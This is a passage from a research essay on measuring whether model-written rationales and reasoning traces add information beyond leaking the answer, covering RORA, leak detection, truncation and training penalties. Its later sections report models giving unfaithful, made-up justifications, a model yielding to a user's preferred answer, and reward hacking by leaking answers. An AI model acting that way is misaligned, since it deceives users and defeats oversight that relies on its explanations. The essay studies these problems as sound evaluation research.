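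The raters also judged almost exactly what RORA aims to measure. Their instructions were to give no credit for rephrasing the answer and to ignore factual errors. This is a reasonable check of whether RORA measures added information, but the correlation is little evidence of whether people would find a high-scoring explanation good overall. Hase and colleagues' crowdworkers, who rated explanations more generally, tended to prefer the ones that leaked the answer.

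The averages are harder to interpret because the scale combines two questions. Flan-T5's average of 0.39 could mean that most of its rationales add nothing and the rest add a little, or that about 65% fail to justify the answer and the other 35% are excellent. The share of −1 ratings would distinguish the two cases.

One of the published examples shows how much the instructions leave out. The question is whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, and the label is True. One rationale gives the wall's length as 1,948 km, mentions that the teams play in Los Angeles and Chicago, and ends with "The answer: yes." The two cities are about 2,800 km apart, so on these figures the answer would be no. (The paper prints this text for both GPT-4 and Flan-T5, presumably by mistake, so it is unclear which model wrote it.)

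The example also contains a leak that nobody planted. Scores for GPT-4's rationales fall from 0.501 in the ablated version to 0.283 in the full one, a far larger drop than for the human facts. The procedure may have removed only stated answers like this one, or some of the reasons too. Adding an answer sentence to GPT-4's rationales would help distinguish these possibilities, but the published test adds one only to human-written rationales.

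Even after this drop, GPT-4's rationales score more than twice as high as the human facts. This difference could be right, because StrategyQA's facts leave out the reasoning steps that connect them, and Jiang and colleagues note that an easy-to-follow argument seems to raise the score. But the raters did not judge the human facts, so we can't check this result against human ratings.

### Age of the evidence and later practice

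Jiang and colleagues published the paper in August 2024, and all four models that wrote the rationales are now old. GPT-4 averaged 2.69 out of 3, so a better model could score only slightly higher. A new study would need harder questions, or a scale that separates a sufficient explanation from an excellent one. The evaluators are small, with T5-base at about 220 million parameters. A larger evaluator would answer more questions without help, so rationales would help less, but it might also detect subtler leaks.

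No other group appears to have published a replication, and no later study appears to use RORA to score explanations. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (2024) cites the RORA paper but does not appear to test the method.

Replication would be practical because Jiang and colleagues have released their code, with scripts for StrategyQA and ECQA. Each type of rationale needs its own detector, infiller and evaluator. Repeating the StrategyQA results for all eight types (four planted versions and four language models) would take 24 models, plus one that sees only the question. Training each with five random seeds would bring the total to 125, which is manageable for models of this size. The scripts also include a setting for n-grams (short sequences of words), which might let the detector catch some stock phrases that single words miss.

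Other researchers still use simpler protection against leaks. In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) gave language models a pair of texts and the correct relation between them, and asked for an explanation. They told the models not to state the answer, and replaced label words and related words such as "contradict" with "XXX". A second model then predicted the relation with the explanation as a hint. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over three predicting models.

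| Dataset | No explanation | Human explanation | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 50 | 61 | 95 |
| StrategyQA | 57 | 64 | 85 |

Zaninello and colleagues link the gains to new and relevant information in the explanations. But a word list does not catch a paraphrased answer, which could produce gains just as large. They also asked the DeepSeek model to explain when the correct relation might not hold, and these explanations still raised accuracy on e-SNLI from 50% to 60%. They found that some of them began with general reasoning that pointed to the correct label and broke off before reaching the opposite case. They report no test with planted leaks, so it is unclear how much of the 95% comes from new information and how much from paraphrased answers.

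Language-model raters would need such a test too. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning in 360 model-written rationales helped reach the correct answer. It called 359 of them helpful, and a human check found it was wrong about the other one. The rationales may all have been good, but the sample included no deliberately empty ones, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have rejected those.

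### A checklist for running or reviewing an evaluation

The planted versions should include other kinds of leaks besides the added answer sentence. The table lists a fuller set, including several that Jiang and colleagues did not use.

| Version to plant | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Human rationale plus the correct answer | About the same score as the rationale alone |
| The same, with the answer reversed only in the test data | No change |
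| Correct answer added to only a quarter of the rationales | No advantage for that quarter |
| Bare answer, in several wordings | Near zero |
| Question restated as a claim | Near zero |
| Facts from a different question plus the correct answer | Near zero |
| For multiple choice, every wrong option rejected without a reason | Near zero |

The different wordings in the fourth row follow Chan and colleagues, who test whether a measure stays stable when a label's form changes but its meaning does not. The sixth row tests whether the evaluator needs relevant facts or any facts will do.

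A report of the results should include:

- The scores of all planted versions, next to the uncorrected scores. The difference shows how much the procedure removed from each type of rationale.
- The accuracy of the evaluator on its training data and of the question-only model on the test data.
- The threshold, the penalty weight λ, the list of flagged words and a sample of the rewrites.
- Results from several random seeds and at least two evaluators. Poché and colleagues, who recommend always including a leaking baseline, used 50 seeds. Explanations helped slightly with three of their four predicting models, but Llama-3.1-8B reversed the pattern.
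- The average length of each type of rationale. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* reports a correlation of 0.895 between V-information and average rationale length across seven datasets, so a higher score may partly reflect longer text.

Some results should stop the use of the score until someone has found and fixed the cause:

- Adding the correct answer changes the score by more than about a tenth of the gap between the human rationale and the restated question. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the change was between 3% and 9% of that gap.
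- Reversing the answer in the test data clearly changes the score. The evaluator is then still using the answer, even if the averages look right.
- The evaluator does no better than chance on its training data, as happens when it has collapsed.
- A restated question or a bare answer scores nearly as high as the rationales under study, as with CoS-E. The score may still separate these rationales from much better ones, but it can't show that they contain reasons.
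- The order of the rationales changes from one seed or evaluator to another. In that case, the evaluation does not support a ranking.

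## Removing answers from long reasoning traces

The rationales that Jiang and colleagues scored were only a few sentences long, but models that reason before answering write far more. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 such models. The average trace length ranged from 686 to 5,716 tokens, depending on the model. In a trace this long, the answer rarely appears in just one sentence. The model derives it step by step, and may then check it and state it several more times. The answer can also be a number, a formula or a filled-in table.

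### Why one list of leaking words fails

RORA's dataset-wide list of flagged words suits True/False questions, because the same two words always state the answer, but the answers to maths problems vary. In AIME, an American school maths competition, they are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the answer to one problem is 204, that number reveals the answer in its trace, but it may be an intermediate result in another. A list of all possible answers would flag nearly every whole number in every trace, while a list without numbers would catch only phrases like "the answer is", which don't reveal the answer.

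A separate list for each problem solves this, but the positions of the flagged words then depend on the answer. For example, blanking out only 204 would mark the steps that produce the answer. RORA's averaging avoids this dependence.

Rewriting also becomes harder. RORA generates one version of a rationale for every possible answer, which would mean 1,000 versions of an AIME trace. Sampling a few wrong answers would reduce that number, but changing "12 × 17 = 204" to "12 × 17 = 205" makes the step false, and changing the factors to match 205 replaces the original reasoning.

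### Finding where a trace first states its answer

The 2026 studies take a simpler approach and search each trace for the first place that states the correct answer to its problem.

Roytburg and colleagues wanted to measure how much a strong model's reasoning helps a weaker one. They gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, the problem and the opening of a trace, and let them continue to an answer. They repeated this, adding three more sentences of the trace each time. A trace's score is roughly the small models' average accuracy over these openings, so a trace that states its answer early can score well without explaining anything.

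They used regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, to find such leaks in MATH, a set of competition problems. Almost half of the matches were in the box that models are told to put around a final answer. Another 27% followed "therefore", and 15% followed wording like "the answer is". Regular expressions don't work for multiple-choice questions, where a trace may discuss every option by its letter. So for GPQA (graduate-level science) and LSAT (logic questions from law school admission tests), a language model, gemma-4-12b-it, judged whether a sentence presents an option as the conclusion or only discusses it.

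The table compares both detectors against hand-assigned labels. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that state an answer, recall is the share of answer statements that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two.

| Dataset | Detector | Sentences checked | Answer statements among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Regular expressions | 100 | 29 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
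| GPQA | Language model | 37 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| LSAT | Language model | 68 | 21 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The regular expressions miss about a quarter of the answer statements, and about a third of the judge's flags are false alarms. The samples are small; GPQA's has only seven answer statements, so one more miss would lower recall by 14 percentage points.

In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided each trace into ten segments of similar length and looked for the earliest one that states the correct answer. For AIME, they searched for the exact number. For MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, they gave a DeepSeek model the segments and the correct answer. They told the model not to solve the problem or piece the answer together from separate steps.

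The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions on each dataset and agreed with all of them, though a sample this small is still compatible with an error rate of about 6%. The judge also had an easier task than gemma, because it was given the correct answer and only had to locate the statement to within a tenth of the trace.

Exact matching can miss an answer written in a different form. For example, a search for "1/2" would miss "0.5". Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, where they use a language model to grade maths answers because fixed rules can reject a correct answer written differently.

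### One trace, three methods

Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each, sells three quarters of the rolls and packs the rest in bags of 2. How many bags does the baker need? The answer is 6. The table shows three methods applied to an invented trace. The judge's column shows the result if the judge follows the instructions gemma received and ignores tentative statements.

| Step | Text | Exact match for "6" | Judge | After cutting at the judge's first flag |
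|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 trays of 8 rolls make 48 rolls. | Flagged | | Kept |
| 2 | It will probably be half a dozen bags. | | | Kept |
| 3 | Three quarters of 48 is 36, so 12 rolls are left. | | | Kept |
| 4 | With 2 rolls per bag, the baker needs 12 ÷ 2 = 6 bags. | Flagged | Flagged | Removed |
| 5 | Check: 6 bags hold 12 rolls, and 36 + 12 = 48. | Flagged | | Removed |
| 6 | The answer is 6. | Flagged | Flagged | Removed |

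Exact matching wrongly flags the number of trays in step 1, which happens to equal the answer, and misses the guess "half a dozen" in step 2. The judge correctly leaves the number of trays unflagged but also misses the guess, so an evaluator could copy the answer from step 2.

Cutting the trace at step 4 removes every later statement of the answer, but it also removes the final division and the check, which are both part of the reasoning. If the judge had detected the guess, the cut would have come before step 2 and left only the total number of rolls. Masking the answer would keep more of the reasoning, but a reader could still calculate the answer from "12 ÷ 2 = [MASK]".

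None of the three methods flags step 3, although only one easy division remains between it and the answer. That seems right, because any derivation has to get close to its answer before reaching it.

### What is lost by cutting at the first leak

Truncation leaves ordinary text with no blanks to interpret, but it discards everything after the answer first appears. The loss is often modest, since Roytburg and colleagues found that the answer first appeared at a median of 87 to 89% of the way through the trace, depending on the dataset. But in 10 to 16% of traces, it appeared before the halfway point, so truncation would remove more than half of the text.

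To see how leaks affected their ranking of the 12 models, they recalculated the scores after excluding every opening with a detected leak. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.87 on MATH, 0.92 on LSAT and 0.61 on GPQA, where six models moved by at least three places. The table gives scores in percent for five of the models, with ranks in brackets.

| Model that wrote the traces | MATH, all openings | MATH, before the leak | GPQA, all openings | GPQA, before the leak |
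|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 60.0 (1st) | 43.1 (6th) | 67.1 (2nd) | 45.4 (9th) |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 57.7 (2nd) | 58.0 (1st) | 67.4 (1st) | 66.0 (1st) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9 (3rd) | 50.7 (3rd) | 63.3 (3rd) | 58.8 (2nd) |
| QwQ-32B | 52.8 (4th) | 55.4 (2nd) | 54.4 (5th) | 49.2 (4th) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.7 (11th) | 29.9 (12th) | 50.3 (9th) | 44.1 (12th) |

Much of Kimi-K2's advantage came from openings that already contained the answer. But two of the MATH scores rose slightly, even though removing answers shouldn't make a trace more helpful. They probably rose because the mix of traces changed. Late openings now come only from traces in which the detector found no earlier leak, and these may belong to easier problems or contain leaks that it missed. The detector found no answer in 16% of the MATH traces, although all of them came from correct solutions.

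Roytburg and colleagues also used traces that lead to a wrong answer to check whether the small models merely copied. The models whose correct traces helped most tended to mislead least when they were wrong, with a positive correlation of 0.64 to 0.81 between the rankings on correct and incorrect traces. If the small models merely copied, the most helpful models should also have misled most. Incorrect traces still lowered the small models' accuracy by 33 percentage points on average.

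### Is the reasoning before the leak useful?

Cheng and colleagues gave four weaker models increasingly long portions of reasoning traces from three stronger models. In one condition the weaker model had to answer at once, and in the other it could continue reasoning first. They recorded when the weaker model first got the answer right, counting only problems that the stronger model had solved.

On AIME, 94.5% of these first successes came at or after the leak when the model had to answer immediately, but 88.1% came before the leak when it could continue reasoning. The text before the leak therefore looks almost worthless unless the model can reason further from it. RORA's evaluators predict the label directly, so they would probably score a truncated maths trace low even if its reasoning were good.

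The 88.1% may overstate how much the traces helped, because the weaker models could solve 16 to 46% of the AIME problems on their own. Cheng and colleagues excluded those problems in a further analysis of the 494 openings that first led to a correct answer without containing it. A language model classified 48% of these openings as mainly setting up an approach and 47% as containing concrete intermediate results. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 classifications they checked.

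On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first successes came before the leak even when the model had to answer immediately, probably because it often knew the answer or could guess among the options. The figure for ZebraLogic was 40.1%, but a complete answer there is a table of houses and attributes, which a trace fills in gradually. At the first success, the trace had stated 82.8% of the table's entries on average, or 37.7% when the model could continue reasoning. For structured answers, tracking the share of the answer stated so far therefore makes more sense than looking for a single moment of leakage.

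Agreement between the weaker models is a rough sign of a leak that can be checked without the correct answer. When all four had to answer immediately on AIME and agreed at two successive steps, the trace had already stated the correct answer in 91.7% of cases, compared with 66.9% for agreement at a single step.

### Traces written with the answer in view

When a model fails to solve a problem, researchers who need a trace for training often show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to that answer. The answer can then influence every step, so even sentences that don't state it can leak it.

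Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write reasoning for the same 935 maths problems with and without seeing the answer, kept only the traces that reached the correct answer, and trained a copy of the model on each set.

A trace counts as answer-first if the correct answer appears in the first fifth of the reasoning. Of the traces written with the answer in view, 47.4% were answer-first, compared with 26.6% of the others. The lower figure still seems high for a model that had not seen the answer. Any mention of the answer counts, so some mentions are probably coincidences, like the 6 trays, and others may be early guesses.

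This definition also affects truncation. Without the answer in view, the median first mention came 59% of the way through the trace, compared with the 87% that Roytburg and colleagues found on MATH using patterns that mostly require a concluding phrase. With the answer in view, the median was 30%, so cutting at the first mention would discard most of a typical trace.

The table gives the trained models' accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

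| Training traces | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2025 | GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.4 | 95.1 | 71.7 | 37.6 |
| Answer shown | 90.5 | 78.9 | 44.4 | 40.2 |

Accuracy falls most on the hardest maths and does not fall on multiple-choice questions. Traces written without the answer and shortened to match the others still gave 95.0% on MATH-500, so length does not explain the loss. Most of the harm came from the request to reason towards the answer. When the answer was still visible but the instruction was to derive it first, accuracy on MATH-500 was 90.7%, and two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Across eight models, the rise in the answer-first rate correlated at 0.96 with the loss of accuracy, so checking a small sample of traces can reveal the risk before any training.

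One of their experiments comes close to removing a leak from long traces. They took the 438 answer-first traces written with the answer in view and deleted only the line that first states the answer, typically 1.4% of the trace. Training on the uncut traces gave 64.2% accuracy on MATH-500, and the edited ones gave 88.8%. Traces for the same problems written without the answer gave 94.0%, so deleting one line recovered 83% of the lost accuracy. The true share may be somewhat smaller, because two other runs with the uncut traces reached 66.0% and 71.8%.

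This result is encouraging for small, targeted edits, but it measures how well the traces work as training material. The edited traces still stated the answer later on, so an evaluator could copy the answer from there.

### Telling the model to hide the answer

Another option is to show the model the answer but tell it not to reveal it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested this with three measures of how strongly a trace depends on an answer the model has seen:

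- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the trace, leaving out words from the question and giving rare words more weight.
- Trajectory anchoring is how much more certain the model is about each next word when it can see the answer.
- Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the initial uncertainty about the answer that the finished trace removes.

Trajectory anchoring can detect an influence that leaves no answer words behind:

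$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(H_t^{\text{hidden}} - H_t^{\text{shown}}\Big)$$

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and H_t is the entropy of the model's prediction for token t, which is high when many tokens seem possible. The model predicts each token twice from the question and the preceding tokens, and the second time it is also given the answer. If the entropy at a typical token falls from 2.0 to 1.5 bits when the answer is included, the anchoring is 0.5 bits.

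The table gives the results on a scale set by reference texts, where lower is better.

| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words but increased the answer's influence on the writing, so a search for answer words would miss the increase. Peng and colleagues compare this effect to people who keep a white bear in mind by trying not to think of it. Writing an outline of steps such as "plan" and "evaluate" first, without specific values, lowered all three measures.

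Probabilistic anchoring is nearly the same as the gain in the plain with/without test divided by the initial uncertainty. A high value counts in favor of an explanation in the plain test but against a trace here. In both cases, the value doesn't distinguish giving reasons for the answer from leaking it.

Training on unrestricted traces lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 70.0% to 33.3%. Accuracy was 40.0% with the outline method, and 44.2% when a model trained to use outlines wrote the traces. However, the training questions contained little competition maths, and the comparison did not include a model trained on traces written without the answer. The experiment by Lee and colleagues is therefore better evidence that seeing the answer causes the harm.

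### Penalising leaks during training

If a model learns to write helpful text by reinforcement learning, it may discover that giving away the answer earns the reward. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, met this problem when training a model to rewrite questions so that other models could solve them more easily. They subtract a fixed penalty from the reward when the rewritten question makes the correct answer too predictable:

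$$R_{\text{leak}} = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y \mid x') + \epsilon} > \tau\right]$$

Here x is the original question, x′ the rewritten one, y the correct answer and τ the threshold. PPL is the answer's perplexity under a separate judge model (lower means easier to predict), and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the perplexity falls from 20 to 2, the ratio is about 10. Its natural logarithm, 2.3, is the average gain in log-probability per token of the answer, so the penalty in effect limits the gain in the with/without test.

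Without the penalty, accuracy rose quickly early in training and then declined. In tests with three solving models on two maths benchmarks, leaving out the penalty lowered final accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM-Plus, accuracy was 61.6% with the penalty and 59.4% without it.

A limit on the gain suits rewritten questions, which should be clearer without making the answer much easier to predict. A reasoning trace, however, is supposed to make the answer easier to predict. In the baker's trace, the answer becomes easy to predict after step 3, so the same limit could penalize a sound derivation. The penalty might work better on the first few steps, where a sudden jump in predictability is more suspicious.

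### What remains untested

None of these studies used gradient attribution to find leaks in reasoning traces, and none rewrote a trace to suit a different answer. RORA's results on short rationales may not hold for long traces.

Detection is especially difficult here because a small classifier that has learned word associations cannot recognise 204 as the answer to a new problem. A larger model could, but it might do so by following the derivation, and its attributions would then flag reasons as well as leaks. Liu and colleagues' finding that integrated gradients can attribute a prediction to the first few words of a text is also more worrying here, because the detector would have to be a large language model.

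A first test could insert one early line stating the answer into traces written without it, and check whether attribution ranks that line above the rest. The test could then rewrite the line to state various wrong answers, train an evaluator on the rewritten traces, and check whether its score returns to that of the original traces.

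## What a good score after removal does not show

Some objections would remain even if every technical problem so far were solved, with the detector finding all the leaks, the infiller changing nothing else, and the evaluator ignoring exactly the rewritten words. These objections concern what the score measures.

### When the conclusion is part of the argument

Take the question whether whales breathe air, with the label True, and a syllogism as the rationale:

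"All mammals breathe air. Whales are mammals. So whales breathe air."

The last sentence only restates the question as a claim, so on its own it should score near zero. But here it is also the conclusion that the two premises entail. Jiang and colleagues write that the best explanations support an answer through some mechanism, such as a deductive chain that starts from axioms. Such a chain ends in its conclusion, so their procedure discounts a step in the kind of explanation they consider best.

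Suppose an evaluator gives True a probability of 0.55 from the question alone, 0.80 with the two premises added, and 0.99 with the whole syllogism. The plain with/without test scores the premises at 0.37 and the syllogism at 0.59. After perfect removal, both score 0.37, which treats the whole difference as leakage. Some of that difference may have been real help, since the conclusion shows how the premises combine.

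The loss is larger if the evaluator reasons poorly. If the premises raise the evaluator's probability only to 0.60, the syllogism scores 0.09, although nothing is missing from it. A looser rationale, such as "Whales have lungs", might raise the probability to 0.85 and score 0.44. The most explicit explanation then scores lowest because the evaluator can't do the step that the explanation had spelled out.

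The usual reply is that credit should depend on the premises. Someone who accepts both premises can work out that whales breathe air, but simply being told so gives a doubter no reason to believe it. If the last line read "So whales do not breathe air", the premises would still be a good reason to answer True. On this view the two versions should score the same, as the planted-leak test also requires.

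I think the reply works for short rationales with an easy last step. It works less well for a proof, where the reader may already know the premises but needs the steps. Repeating the scoring with a stronger evaluator is a partial check. If the syllogism's score rises, the smaller evaluator may have been failing at the inference, but the stronger evaluator is also more likely to know already that whales breathe air.

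### When the evaluator does not need the explanation

If the question-only model already gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, no rationale can score above 0.02. The score then depends more on what the evaluator already knows than on the rationale.

Poché and colleagues studied this problem with the ConSim protocol. The simulator sees 20 texts with a classifier's predictions and sometimes explanations, then predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct class would score about 0.5.

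Poché and colleagues first repeated the original ConSim comparison with different classifiers and a different simulator. The comparison covers methods that split a classifier's internal activity into "concepts" and describe each one by typical words. The ranking was broadly the same, with sparse autoencoders first and two older decompositions, PCA and SVD, still near the bottom. The researchers then extended the test to six datasets, four simulators and two more kinds of explanation, attributions and free-text rationales.

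For three of the simulators, concepts usually added only one to three points over the same prompt without explanations, and rationales did not reliably help any of them. Ten attribution methods, including integrated gradients, were statistically indistinguishable, with the first-ranked method only 0.001 to 0.004 ahead of the others.

Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly classify the texts themselves. Several observations fit this:

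- The scores above 0.7 without explanations came from simulators that saw only the task description and the class names. Even a simulator that matches every correct prediction has to share 40% of the classifier's mistakes to reach 0.7.
- Predictions from different prompts, with and without explanations, agreed in 77 to 90% of cases.
- On film reviews, simulators without examples named the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time, but matched the classifier only about half the time.
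- An explicit instruction to reproduce another classifier's output generally lowered the scores.

Two methods had the same average score, 0.712, for a classifier that sorts biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, but they explained "dentist" differently. One described it with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while the other listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against that label.

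Poché and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves the simulators ignored the explanations. Explanations helped more on hard distinctions, such as anger against annoyance, where the simulators could not simply give the right answer. The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the results may not hold for larger models.

As a remedy, ConSim replaces the class names with codes. In that setting, the top-scoring explanation was classes-as-concepts, a dummy that only names the class. Its average score was 0.138 above no explanation and 0.022 above the sparse autoencoder. With the class names visible, its average score differed from no explanation by only 0.002.

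Synonyms and descriptions can also reveal the codes. A concept described by "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" identifies the dentists almost as clearly as the word "dentist". Some of the sparse autoencoder's score with hidden names may therefore also come from leakage.

Poché and colleagues recommend using a baseline that leaks the answer, many random seeds, more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and new or difficult tasks. They also recommend using several simulators, preferably strong ones, and reporting results, effect sizes and significance separately for each.

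RORA's target is the correct answer rather than a classifier's prediction, so it can't oversample the classifier's errors. The nearest equivalent is to keep only questions that a model does badly on when given the question alone. This model should be separate from the scoring model. Otherwise, some questions will be selected because the scoring model happened to do badly on them, and ordinary variation between training runs could look like help from the rationale.

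*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* deals with easy questions by dividing the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the score is the share of errors removed, a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 75%, since each removes half of the errors. The score becomes noisy when few errors are left, and it can't show whether the evaluator used the explanation at all. The same doubt applies to human test subjects. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out that it is hard to make sure people rely on the explanation rather than their knowledge of the world.

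### Informative, true and faithful

Even an evaluator that depends on the rationale and ignores every leak may be learning from a falsehood. Here is an invented rationale for the question whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse:

"Chuck Norris was a cavalry officer. Cavalry officers ride horses."

The rationale doesn't state the answer, and its premises support True. An evaluator that treats the first sentence as true will give True a higher probability, so the rationale can score well even though I made that sentence up. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that RORA measures informativeness, and that a good rationale should also be factual and consistent, which their method does not directly address.

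The score also does not show whether a rationale is faithful, meaning whether it reflects what produced the model's answer. RORA compares a text with the correct label and never runs the model that wrote the text. If a person and a model wrote the same sentence for different reasons, both would get the same score, whatever threshold or penalty was chosen.

Wiegreffe and colleagues quote a warning from earlier work that a model might "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation". They looked for signs of a real connection between a model's answers and its explanations. In one test, they added noise inside the model and checked whether its answers and explanations got worse together. In the other, they used gradients to check whether the same input words mattered for both. Their T5 models did well on both tests, but Wiegreffe and colleagues call such an association necessary for faithfulness,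 which leaves open whether it is enough.

Kalyvas and colleagues warn that when a model identifies its key evidence before editing a text, the evidence it selects may reflect the structure of the prompt more than the decision.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives a StrategyQA example of an explanation that is true and informative but misleading about the model. GPT-4 said that a BLT, which contains bacon, is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, GPT-4 said it is not.

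A false explanation can also describe a model's behaviour correctly. In their other example, a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly. This is false, but it matches the model's behaviour if the model also predicts that penguins can fly.

### Testing the explanation on a changed question

Both examples use a different test, counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a changed question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues used changed questions partly to avoid leakage, since an explanation may already contain the answer to the original question.

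In their version, annotators decide whether the explanation and the original answer together entail an answer to the changed question. Precision is the share of these entailed answers that match the model's actual answers. This test relies on entailment, which causes problems for removal. For example, the whale syllogism implies that dolphins breathe air, so it gets credit if the model also answers that they do.

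GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84% on StrategyQA's yes/no questions. When Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested the measure by making models justify the answer they had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so it does detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01 to 0.02), although the annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. The models are old, but the result is a good reason not to substitute human approval for this test.

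Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation contributed. Later studies therefore compare a judge's predictions with and without it, showing the original answer both times so that restating it earns nothing:

$$\Delta = \text{Score}\big[P(x, y, e, x')\big] - \text{Score}\big[P(x, y, x')\big]$$

Here x is the original question, y the model's answer to it, e the explanation and x′ the changed question. P is the judge's prediction, and the score measures how well P matches the model's actual answer to x′.

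*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies this to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients whose records differ in one or two details. With the models' explanations, the judges made 11 to 37% fewer prediction errors. But about 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five judges to the wrong prediction.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved, again killing the men. The second answer contradicts that principle, but the first explanation looks reasonable on its own.

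### Attributions in words against models' own reasons

Hong and Roth used the same test to compare the models' own explanations with attributions put into words. Their attribution method alters parts of a passage and measures the effect on the model's answer. They then quote the most important sentence or word in a template, and in one version a language model rewrites this evidence to make it more fluent.

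The table gives the gain in exact matches, in percentage points. GPT-5-mini is the judge in the first three columns. The last column shows results from a separate test, in which a small student model trains on Llama's explanations and then answers new questions without them.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Llama, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama, trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 | −1.0 |
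| That sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 | −1.0 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Evidence rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 | 15.3 |

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, a quoted sentence helps far more than a model's own after-the-fact justification. It also helps more than a randomly chosen sentence, which raised exact matches for Llama by only 4.5 points. Hong and Roth conclude that the attribution identifies something specific.

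I am less sure, because the judge's prompt contains both questions, the first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. A sentence quoted from the passage therefore gives the judge new text, which may answer the second question. Many of the unanswerable questions in the dataset are modeled on answerable ones, so two questions may well depend on the same sentence. This could explain why the most important sentence beats a random one.

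Other results fit this suspicion. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points, and the student, which does get the passage, gained nothing from the quoted sentences. But it doesn't explain why adding one word to the quoted sentence halves the gain for Llama. The extra word may draw the judge back to the original answer. Giving the judge the passage in both conditions would be an easy way to find out.

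### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

If the test measures a useful property, one can also train models to have it. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that lets a simulator predict the model's answer to a changed question. When the reasoning fails this test, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it, and the successful versions become training data.

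In the main setting, the original question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and the changed question leaves it out. Good reasoning should mention the cue's influence when, and only when, the cue changed the answer. In one example, the trained model argues that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gives the answer the user wanted.

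Hase and Potts measure success with the geometric mean of two rates, the share of influenced answers and the share of uninfluenced answers that the simulator correctly identifies. This score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, the simulator identified 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of the uninfluenced answers. The low false alarm rate matters because a model could otherwise succeed by always saying that it was influenced.

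The method helped much less with ordinary changed questions, where simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, since a simulator that never saw the reasoning also improved. The method also helped little with cues against an answer, raising the combined measure from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.

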